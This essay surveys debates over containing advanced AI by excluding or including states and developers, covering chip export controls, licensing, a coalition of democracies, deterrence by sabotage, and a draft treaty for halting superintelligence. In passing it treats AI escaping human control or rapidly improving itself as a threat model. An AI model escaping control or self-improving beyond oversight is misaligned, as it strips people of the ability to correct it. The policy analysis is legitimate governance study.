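# Containing advanced AI: whether to exclude or include developers and states

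## What containing AI means, and the ways to keep someone in or out

Containing AI means keeping its spread and harms within limits that societies choose, through joint action by AI developers, governments and civil society. Any plan for containment has to settle who takes part. A government or company can exclude another actor by denying it chips, the use of models, permission to develop AI or a say in the rules. It can also include that actor by granting one or more of these, usually on condition that the actor accepts obligations. Most policies combine exclusion and inclusion, and people who agree about the dangers of AI disagree sharply about how much of each to use.

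### A word from the Cold War

On 22 February 1946 George Kennan, a diplomat at the US embassy in Moscow, sent Washington a cable of some 5,000 words explaining Soviet behaviour. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram*, he argued that internal forces drove Soviet policy and that only firm resistance would check it, so the US was wrong to assume that economic and diplomatic incentives could win better behaviour. In July 1947, in an article signed "X", he called for a "patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". The West would block Soviet expansion wherever it appeared, without starting a war, and Kennan expected the strain eventually to produce what American Foreign Relations calls "the gradual mellowing or breakup of the Soviet system". The doctrine guided US policy for four decades, though Kennan complained that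 the Truman administration had made it more military than he intended. He also wanted Washington to frame its demands so that Moscow could comply without much loss of prestige, as the extract in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Cold War* shows.

Mustafa Suleyman applied the word "containment" to technology. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, later co-founded Inflection AI, and now runs Microsoft AI, so his proposals would bind him too. His book *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, discusses AI and synthetic biology together. In the passage that Rowe (2025) reprinted in *From the Page*, Suleyman defines containment as the power to restrain a technology and, where necessary, shut it down, whether it is still in development or already in public use.

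In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) compared his idea with Kennan's and called for an effort as broad as the early Cold War's, with laws, treaties, a mass movement and a change of culture inside technology companies. Kennan's doctrine named an enemy from the start, but Suleyman wanted a balance of power "not between competing actors but between humans and their tools". In his version, every state and developer begins, at least in principle, on the same side, and an actor becomes an outsider by refusing the limits or because the others do not trust it to keep them.

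Suleyman has since also used the word more narrowly. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he uses "contain" to mean "secure and control" a single, very capable AI system. By December 2026 he was urging companies to stop developing models they cannot reliably control, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). The question of whom to exclude arises from the wider sense of 2023 and 2024, which concerns a technology and everyone who might hold it.

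### "Not possible" and "must be possible"

One chapter of Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". Suleyman bases the first claim on history, arguing that useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and then spread. Gutenberg had the only printing press in Europe in the 1440s; fifty years later the continent had about 1,000. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after he invented the automobile, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman calls nuclear weapons an exception, but only "a very partial and uneasy" one.

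Suleyman (2023) sees incentives behind the pattern. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from his book, describes states that want to lead in a technology, for pride and security, but also want to restrain it because they fear what it will do to them. Regulation can't remove the desire to lead, and it doesn't stop accidents or determined criminals either.

The argument for the second chapter title rules out the alternatives to containment. A full halt to progress is neither feasible nor practical, according to Diplomatic Courier's summary, and unchecked progress leads to the harms the book describes. This explains why one would want containment to work but doesn't show that it can. The historical case also has a weakness. Presses and engines are famous because they spread, so a list of famous inventions will leave out most of those that societies dropped or restricted early.

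Suleyman offers questions for judging how hard a technology will be to contain, and they are more useful than either slogan. Does it have one use or many? Is it a physical object or software? Is its price falling? Do safe alternatives exist, as they did for the refrigerant gases that destroyed ozone? Can a small group do outsized damage with it, and can it run without human oversight? Does it favour attack over defence, and does it bring a large strategic advantage? By nearly all of these measures, AI is hard to contain.

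AI looks easier to contain on the last question, whether its makers face constraints of resources or engineering. Training and running AI models takes compute, meaning processing power, and specialised chips supply most of it. Making those chips requires rare machines and knowledge. Even the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and on factories in Taiwan and elsewhere in East Asia, as Mallaby pointed out in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion. An input that so few suppliers make is a chokepoint, meaning that whoever controls it can deny it to others. Suleyman claims only that such constraints help "in the near term", but they explain why so much of the debate about exclusion concerns chips.

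### Ten steps, and who would take them

The book ends with ten steps toward containment, which start with engineers and widen to the public:

1. Much more research on technical safety, on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audits, to check that safety measures work.
3. Delay, with chokepoints and export controls to buy time.
4. Critics who help to build the technology.
5. Companies that pursue a public purpose along with profit.
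6. Governments that build technology themselves and set standards.
7. Treaties, on the model of those for nuclear weapons.
8. A culture among technologists that takes safety to heart.
9. Popular movements.
10. Coherence, so that all these measures reinforce one another.

Coherence may be the hardest to achieve, because the list includes both exclusion and inclusion. A government that denies a rival chips to buy time must later ask that same rival to sign a treaty.

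Reviewers doubted that anyone could carry out the programme. In Air University's review of *The Coming Wave*, US Air Force captain Brad Worley calls most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of bureaucracy and cost, and adds that Suleyman himself concedes the task is nearly impossible. Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, argue that landing on the Moon was a daunting engineering problem, while an international safety programme is more like ending poverty, where people agree on neither the goal nor the method. They note that Suleyman often writes about what "we" must do, and they call this "we" elusive because it variously means the book's two authors, AI researchers, scientists in general, the West and all humanity. They also ask whether any nation or international body could even detect dangerous AI development around the world, let alone prevent it.

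Suleyman had already made this point in the book, where he writes that "There is no functional 'we' here" and calls the grand "we" meaningless at present. He proposes building one. That is a fair reply to the charge of naivety, but the whole difficulty then lies in how to build it, and someone has to decide who belongs.

Suleyman's own small-scale attempt went badly. While at DeepMind, he spent two years helping to set up an ethics board for Google, as he told 80,000 Hours in 2023. The nine independent members would have had no legal power to block a technology and would have seen only what the company chose to show them. One of them was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and her past remarks about gay and transgender people set off a campaign against the board. Three members resigned, then she did, and the board collapsed within a week. Suleyman blames the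 political climate of the time. The episode also shows that the choice of members can bring down even a board with little power before it has done any work.

### Inclusive and impermeable

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman proposed five principles for making AI governance work. Governance should be precautionary, preventing harm before it happens; agile, changing as fast as the technology does; and targeted, using different tools for different risks. It should also be inclusive and impermeable, two principles that bear directly on whom to let in.

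"Inclusive" means that everyone whose cooperation is needed for the rules to work in practice takes part in making them. Bremmer and Suleyman put technology companies first because, in their view, governments "neither understand nor control AI". They would have companies attend summits and sign agreements, and would also give seats to scientists, trade unions and civil society groups. States would keep a final veto and have to guard against companies that bend the rules to their own advantage.

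"Impermeable" means that the rules should cover every country and every stage of the supply chain, from chip factories to users, without gaps. Eurasia Group's *5 Principles for AI Governance* (2023) contrasts AI with climate change, where each country's effort adds to the total, so even a partial agreement helps. With AI, it argues, one dangerous model from one careless or hostile actor could harm everybody, so the scheme is "only as good as the worst-governed country, company, or technology".

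The two principles support each other up to a point. Companies can more easily apply rules they helped to write, and an agreement that binds both China and the United States has fewer gaps than one that binds only one of them. But a powerful state or developer can demand weaker limits, a later start or an exemption as a condition of joining, and each concession opens a gap in the agreement. The alternative is for a small coalition of states or developers to accept strict common rules and then try to slow everyone else. This leaves holdouts, which are actors that remain outside the coalition, by choice or because it excluded them, and continue developing the technology.

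Bremmer and Suleyman want an agreement with "entry easy enough to compel participation and exit costly enough to deter noncompliance". They suggest that Washington and Beijing might act together against proliferation beyond the agreement, if necessary with "interventionist cybertools". That assumes the two main rivals have already joined. In the same article, they write that both governments see AI as a zero-sum contest and are working to deprive each other of the inputs for the next generation of models.

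How serious the conflict is depends on whether a single gap would make containment fail. If it would, a coalition that leaves out one capable actor achieves little. Suleyman takes a milder view in the third step of *The Coming Wave*, where he says the wave can be slowed for a while and in some areas, and that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable". On that view, incomplete containment is still worth having. The stricter premise looks right for some dangers, such as a model that helps its user make a pathogen. For others, such as fraud or lost jobs, harm probably grows with the number of actors and the scale of use, so containing only some actors would still do some good.

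### What an actor can be in on, or out of

The developers that matter most here are frontier developers, the companies or state projects able to train AI models at or near the most capable level. At the end of 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all headquartered in California, although Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based mainly in London. Other US companies, such as Meta and Microsoft, are behind them, as are several developers in China, whose best models trail by some months.

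Exclusion can take four forms.

| Excluded from | What the actor lacks | Example: a state | Example: a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips, chip-making machines or other means of building AI | China, under US controls on advanced chips | Zhipu, a Chinese company on the US Entity List from January 2025 |
| Use of models | Access to a finished model | A country with no frontier developer, if foreign suppliers turn it away | Rivals of Microsoft, which lack its early access to OpenAI's best models |
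| Development | Permission to build AI of a certain kind or strength | No clear case in AI; the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to build bombs | Microsoft until 2025, under its contract with OpenAI |
| Rule-making | A voice where others set the rules | China, absent from the Seoul Declaration of May 2024 | Any company, where governments alone negotiate |

An actor can be included in one way and excluded in another. Zhipu is the clearest case. On 21 May 2024 it joined 15 other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in safety commitments that the British and South Korean governments had arranged for a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the companies promised to publish the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy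 a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Eight months later the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, a register of organisations that it considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) accuses the company of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Suppliers now need a licence to send Zhipu anything that falls under US export rules, including American chips, and officials refuse by default.

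China's government was in a different position from the Chinese company. The leaders' declaration from the same summit, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names ten countries and the European Union, but not China. The law firm Freshfields noted that China also did not join the 27 countries that agreed a ministerial statement the next day. A list of signatories doesn't show whether an absent state declined to sign or was never invited to, and the two cases call for different remedies.

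Microsoft's partnership contract with OpenAI gave it early access to OpenAI's best models, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that the contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that equals people across a broad range of tasks, until the two companies renegotiated in 2025. Most countries are in a weaker position. Bremmer and Suleyman expect these countries' access to depend on their relations with a handful of rich companies and states.

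Exclusion often serves nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. This is hard to do with software. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or change it, and nobody can later withdraw it from a particular user. Developers can also use distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers to copy part of its ability without having the original. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that publishing every new generation of frontier models would eventually give small groups state-like powers. He thought the open models of 2023 did not pose this danger, and admitted that, as the head of a well-funded AI company, he had an interest in making this argument.

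Inclusion depends on verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means that a party keeps its commitments. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief* that Suleyman now wants developers to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. Suleyman said in that interview that the companies had discussed outside evaluators for years, but still had to find a neutral party, define what evaluators inside a company would do, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators.

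## The case for keeping developers and states out, and its critics

The argument for exclusion begins with the claim that risk grows with the number of actors. If every developer able to build a dangerous model has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 3 percent with three developers and 26 percent with thirty. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but the same arithmetic applies to any disaster that one actor can cause alone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a related effect, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone when developers disagree about what is safe.

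The calculation assumes that exclusion leaves each remaining actor's risk unchanged. But a developer that fears falling behind may skip safety tests, and one that has lost its suppliers may stop sharing what it knows about accidents. Exclusion would then reduce the number of actors while making some of those that remain more dangerous. Much of the dispute is about which effect is larger.

Supporters also argue that a lead would allow time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues think this plan assumes too much. China would have to refrain from a preventive attack while the United States built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable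 than people. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It would also have to be willing to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a lead only gives the United States the opportunity to slow down.

Exclusion is practicable because the supply of chips can be restricted. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares chips with the machinery for enriching uranium, and estimates that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. According to the same article, the comparison fails in one important respect, because nuclear programmes divide fairly sharply into civil and military ones and AI programmes do not.

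Finally, a small group can agree faster than a large one. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a deal gets harder as AI development spreads, because there are more governments to satisfy. However, the small group he has in mind is the United States and China, each bringing its allies. A group of democracies might agree on common rules sooner, but it would leave out China, the second-largest AI power.

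### Acting at the border and acting through the law

A government keeps a foreign state out mostly by banning the export of chips and chip-making machines, which doesn't require that state's consent. It restricts developers through laws that require licences to build or release models, set thresholds of compute above which duties begin, and limit the publication of a model's weights (its trained parameters). These laws bind only the developers within the government's reach, and they restrict its own citizens as well as its rivals.

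Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out both versions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Under his rules for developers, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a compute threshold for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of a model if the risk were unacceptable. Amodei compares this to how aviation regulators treat aircraft. It comes close to a licence, although developers would need approval to release a model but not to train one.

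Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, argues that this would give Anthropic a commercial advantage. Anthropic already does such testing, so the rule would cost it little, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would face a new burden. A high threshold would spare most of them at first, because few train models anywhere near the frontier. But as Barnett explains, when developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with less compute, regulators have to lower the threshold, and the rule then catches smaller developers.

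The problem is most acute with open-weight models. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead suggests tiers of openness, in which developers could release more capable models more widely if they have shown that this is safe.

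The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject licences, open-weight bans and export controls in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule, and that governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce one as training gets cheaper. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop, for example whether every new model would need approval or researchers would need permission to move abroad. They cite a 1995 bill that followed the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

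The virologist ban at least answers their question, because it covers only models with one specified ability. But measurement is difficult, and Barnett, who favours much stronger controls, concedes that test results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei applies the case for exclusion to states. He writes that a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, so he wants democracies to hold the lead together and deny it to their adversaries.

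Members of Amodei's coalition would share chips and chip-making equipment freely. They would adopt compatible safety standards, so that a company could satisfy several governments at once. Their police and intelligence services would jointly track terrorists who try to use AI. Members would pool AI-based cyberdefences, drones and intelligence to defend one another. Trade policy would spread the economic benefits among them, and shared rules for approving medicines would bring AI-designed drugs to patients sooner. The coalition would deny adversaries advanced chips and the machines to make them. Amodei credits existing US controls on China with much of the American lead and wants allies to adopt similar ones.

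The coalition would begin with democracies that already share its values and later admit less natural partners that accept its standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs. Amodei hopes the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out will eventually bring in the whole world. If they don't, he says the coalition should "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remain committed to repression. This is containment in Kennan's sense, directed at governments. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* points out the resemblance.

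Jordan Ryan replied within days in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), published by the Toda Peace Institute. Ryan welcomes the proposed testing rules but thinks the international half of the plan contradicts them. An engineered pathogen or an AI system out of control would harm both members and non-members, so inspectors have to see the places where the dangers arise, which may be outside the coalition. Countries are also more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Ryan observes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay once, as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyberdefences leave many of them badly exposed.

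A defender of the coalition could answer that denying others chips partly replaces verification, since nobody has to inspect a data centre that its owner cannot fill with chips. This holds for most countries as long as the coalition can restrict the chip supply, but not for China, which already has a great deal of compute. Amodei can defend the coalition's legitimacy by noting that other countries may join later, though they would have to accept standards that the founders had written.

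Ryan also notes a difficulty for the alternative, which is designing inspections that work and that governments will accept. In 2001 the United States walked away from ten years of talks on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. Ryan takes this as a reason to start early. It also suggests that broad membership does not by itself produce inspections, and that the coalition's strongest member might refuse them.

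Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly open talks on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would play a central part in setting the standards, and arms-control experts would design checks that can work between rivals. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition could then certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. Ryan gives no reason why the United States or China would let such a body make decisions about their own models.

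### Excluding terrorists, deterring great powers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang separate insiders from outsiders differently. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They would exclude "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and they recommend deterrence towards great powers.

To stop rogue actors, they want governments to control advanced chips as they do enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips and their recipient, and even trusted buyers would have to report every resale or relocation. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to confirm that the chips were still there. A chip can also estimate which country it is in by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known points, and it could switch itself off if it had crossed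 a forbidden border. Developers would protect their models' weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and check customers' identities so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not.

The three do not try to protect weights from a superpower's spies. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies, and that removing them would drive talent abroad.

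Hendrycks and colleagues call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one great power tried to build a superintelligence to dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert damage to training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and bomb them as a last resort. Since each side knows this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because satellites would find the site and China would not wait for the project to finish before responding.

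Here they disagree with Amodei. They write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and Amodei's coalition would impose one on China. In practice the two policies would overlap, because a system that tracks every chip to stop terrorists would also find chips on their way to China. The paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China.

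Rendall and colleagues are less sure that sabotage would follow. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, although either might do so if it had evidence that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. If Rendall and colleagues are right, exclusion is less likely to start a war than Hendrycks and colleagues fear, but the threat of sabotage is also less likely to stop a reckless project.

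A race is the more likely reaction. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke it into one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues instead that adversaries are already speeding up their offensive capabilities, so the West must keep control of where the technology goes. The disagreement is largely about what Beijing would do if Washington held back, and public statements are weak evidence of that.

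Exclusion also strengthens the developers and states that remain. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could serve a dictator at home. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if many products depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, and only those models' makers have the deep access that safety research needs.

Amodei accepts part of this, writing that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI. He would ban fully autonomous weapons at home, stop the government from buying personal data in bulk to analyse Americans, and put companies under independent oversight, which he says Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust provides. Members of the coalition would have to adopt similar safeguards, and someone would have to enforce them against the United States. Fudan University recounts that the US government ordered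 Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models the day after the essay appeared.

### Misuse, and the case for resilience

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that AI could soon help terrorists attack power grids or make pathogens, and that society is not ready. But she thinks long-term exclusion is the wrong remedy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she writes that policy can target either the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, which keep getting more expensive, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. The first developer to reach a fixed capability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a good gaming chip is often enough.

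Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

She proposes using the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Once tests show what frontier models can do, governments know what criminals will soon be able to do, and can prepare. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, use the best models for work on defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and fund broad-spectrum antivirals. She supports keeping the newest models private for a while to lengthen the buffer.

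Toner concedes that export controls can reduce the number of actors able to train frontier models, even though they cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. She also concedes that her argument does not cover AI that escapes human control, and that the buffer may be too short if progress is very fast. She has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, in which case they differ from her mostly on what to do with the time. Governments have not always decided which goal they are pursuing. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on the goal of the US chip controls.

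Narayanan and Kapoor go further and make resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the main defence. They argue that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, so one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it. They put the gap between the best models and those available to everyone at a few months at most. They also point to automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. These tools have been freely available for years, and defenders made them part of ordinary security work.

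Biology is the harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Hendrycks and colleagues, and Amodei, believe attackers have a strong advantage there, so a defence that works for software may fail against a biological virus. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a bioterrorist also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of those points whether or not AI supplied the instructions. This is a persuasive reason to intervene now, but it does not show that these measures would be enough. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to act together, which the US government does poorly, and that nonproliferation might be necessary for a superintelligence.

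### How long exclusion can last

Barnett supplies the figures that matter most for feasibility. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but can then run on only a few. He also collects estimates of how quickly better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today, assuming that training time and chip quality stay the same.

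| Years from now | Chips needed, at 3 times less a year | Chips needed, at 60 times less a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | about 33,000 | about 1,700 |
| 2 | about 11,000 | about 28 |
| 3 | about 3,700 | fewer than 1 |
| 8 | about 15 | fewer than 1 |

Governments have most of a decade at the slow rate, or about two years at the fast rate, before a small group could train such a model. Better chips would shorten both periods.

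These figures affect some kinds of exclusion more than others. Leading developers also benefit from better algorithms and keep buying more chips, so a state without those chips can stay behind the frontier for as long as the chokepoint lasts. Keeping a particular dangerous ability within a small circle is much harder, and a theft or an open release can end the attempt in a day. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy of a model has been deleted.

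Barnett concludes that governments must be able to prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. He describes a regime that would forbid training above a set amount of compute, require all but small clusters of chips to be kept in monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. The regime would bind insiders as well as outsiders, and it would have to be global, because a dangerous model could come from any country and because states will hold back for long only if they can check that their rivals are doing the same.

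He asks governments to keep the option of imposing this later, rather than impose it now, and to act early to protect that option because some losses are permanent. A government that refuses inspectors can later accept them, but it can hardly erase knowledge of a more efficient way to train models or recover chips that have spread among thousands of owners. Nobody knows in advance how much spread is too much, so a government that waits for a clear signal may get it too late.

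Kapoor and Narayanan distrust this kind of reasoning because it justifies restricting people before there is clear evidence of harm. The first steps Barnett recommends, tracking chips and making developers report what their models can do, are fairly mild. The full regime is stricter and could involve regular interviews with AI researchers about their work and, if dangerous models already existed, monitoring of even small clusters. That is close to the escalation Kapoor and Narayanan predict.

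For now, Barnett would limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and instead offer them the use of chips in large data centres. He would allow exports of chip-making machines only to places likely to accept inspection later. He would also have the United States and China start telling each other where their major AI data centres are.

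## The case for bringing rivals and outsiders in, and its critics

The argument for inclusion starts from Ryan's objection to Amodei's coalition, that refusing to sell chips to a country does not keep out a virus designed there. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Sumaya Nur Adan gives the example of biological design tools, AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon. These tools need relatively little compute, so many countries may already be able to build a harmful one. If a single government lets someone publish it, all the others are exposed.

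Superintelligence raises the same problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

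Verification also needs the other side's cooperation. Intelligence services can probably find any data centre with about 10,000 or more H100s (Nvidia chips used as a unit of computing capacity), because of its size and power use. But a satellite picture doesn't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors have to go inside to find out, or the owner has to accept monitoring equipment. A country that others have shut out has little reason to agree to either.

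Like Ryan, Adan expects governments to be more committed to rules they helped write. Sharing the benefits of AI may also weaken the motive to race. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that falling behind would matter less to a state if a neutral coalition also held powerful AI. That should reassure a country in second or third place more than the leader, which has to give something up. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is still the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if that is right, each government would have to believe that the other was holding back, which again requires verification.

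### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Peter Barnett, have drafted a complete treaty in fifteen articles. It sets out the kind of regime that Barnett wants governments to keep possible. The treaty would stop everyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely, which may take decades. Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would threaten everybody, whoever built it, so they are willing to give up the American lead.

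The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer shows inspectors its code and data, uses only listed methods, and needs the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
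| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By then developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴, which people could keep using. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times 10²⁴, as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

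Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. A developer with 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners would still own their chips, though those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared computations to check whether the owner had described them truthfully. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training with present methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

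Members would have 120 days to find, list and move all these chips, but the paper's own plan for doing so is slower. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and reach those above 100 by day 100, but would take two years to cover the smallest. Most chips are in a few large data centres, so the early steps would cover most of the world's capacity, but many members would still miss the deadline they had agreed to.

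A cap on compute also fails if training keeps getting more efficient. The draft assumes that efficiency triples each year, the lowest of the estimates that Barnett collected, but the transformer design behind today's language models alone increased it sevenfold. Members would therefore ban or supervise research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

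American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers in total. They are less confident about catching a few people who pursue a different approach to AI on ordinary computers.

### Obligations for everyone, decisions for two

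An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body would handle daily work. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The two founders could later admit other powerful states to the Council.

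| | Chips | Training above the limit | Say in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Yes, under monitoring | Banned | A veto each |
| Other members | Yes, under monitoring | Banned | May propose changes and attend a conference every three years |
| Non-members | Members refuse sales by default | Members may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force | None |

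The plan gives China an equal voice and puts American and Chinese developers under the same ban. It excludes almost every other state from rule-making, because amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. If it then worked towards superintelligence, the other members could attack its facilities. Membership would be closer to compulsory than voluntary for a country that wants advanced chips.

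The vetoes also create a gap in the treaty's inspections. A member that suspected another of hiding a data centre could ask for a challenge inspection, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus. Washington or Beijing could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both rely on their own intelligence services, giving them everything the technical body learns, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. A refusal would also be some evidence of a violation, though not proof.

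### Milder designs and shared benefits

Most proposals for inclusion would not halt frontier development. Ho and colleagues describe an international organisation that would set safety standards, help governments apply them, and perhaps check that they do. Members could reward participation with access to AI models or compute. They could also refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries not certified by the UN's aviation agency.

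Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, bases his proposal on nuclear energy governance. An agency would write safeguards, monitor compliance, eventually inspect large data centres, and promote beneficial uses. A companion treaty, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let members export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Because chips fall behind the frontier within a few years, a country could not just stockpile them and then ignore the rules.

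Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin as a group of American allies without China. He cites the hostility between the two powers, China's objections to US chip controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. His scheme would still let countries join later, since one that came into compliance could buy chips again. But as long as China stayed out, the agency would have no inspectors in the country whose AI worries its members most.

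Ho and colleagues propose sharing AI's benefits through a partnership between governments and companies, modelled partly on Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. The partnership would buy or develop AI for people whom companies serve badly, for instance because models handle their languages poorly. Membership could be a reward for adopting stricter regulation. Belfield reports similar proposals from Anne Bouverot, who led France's AI summit. She called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries.

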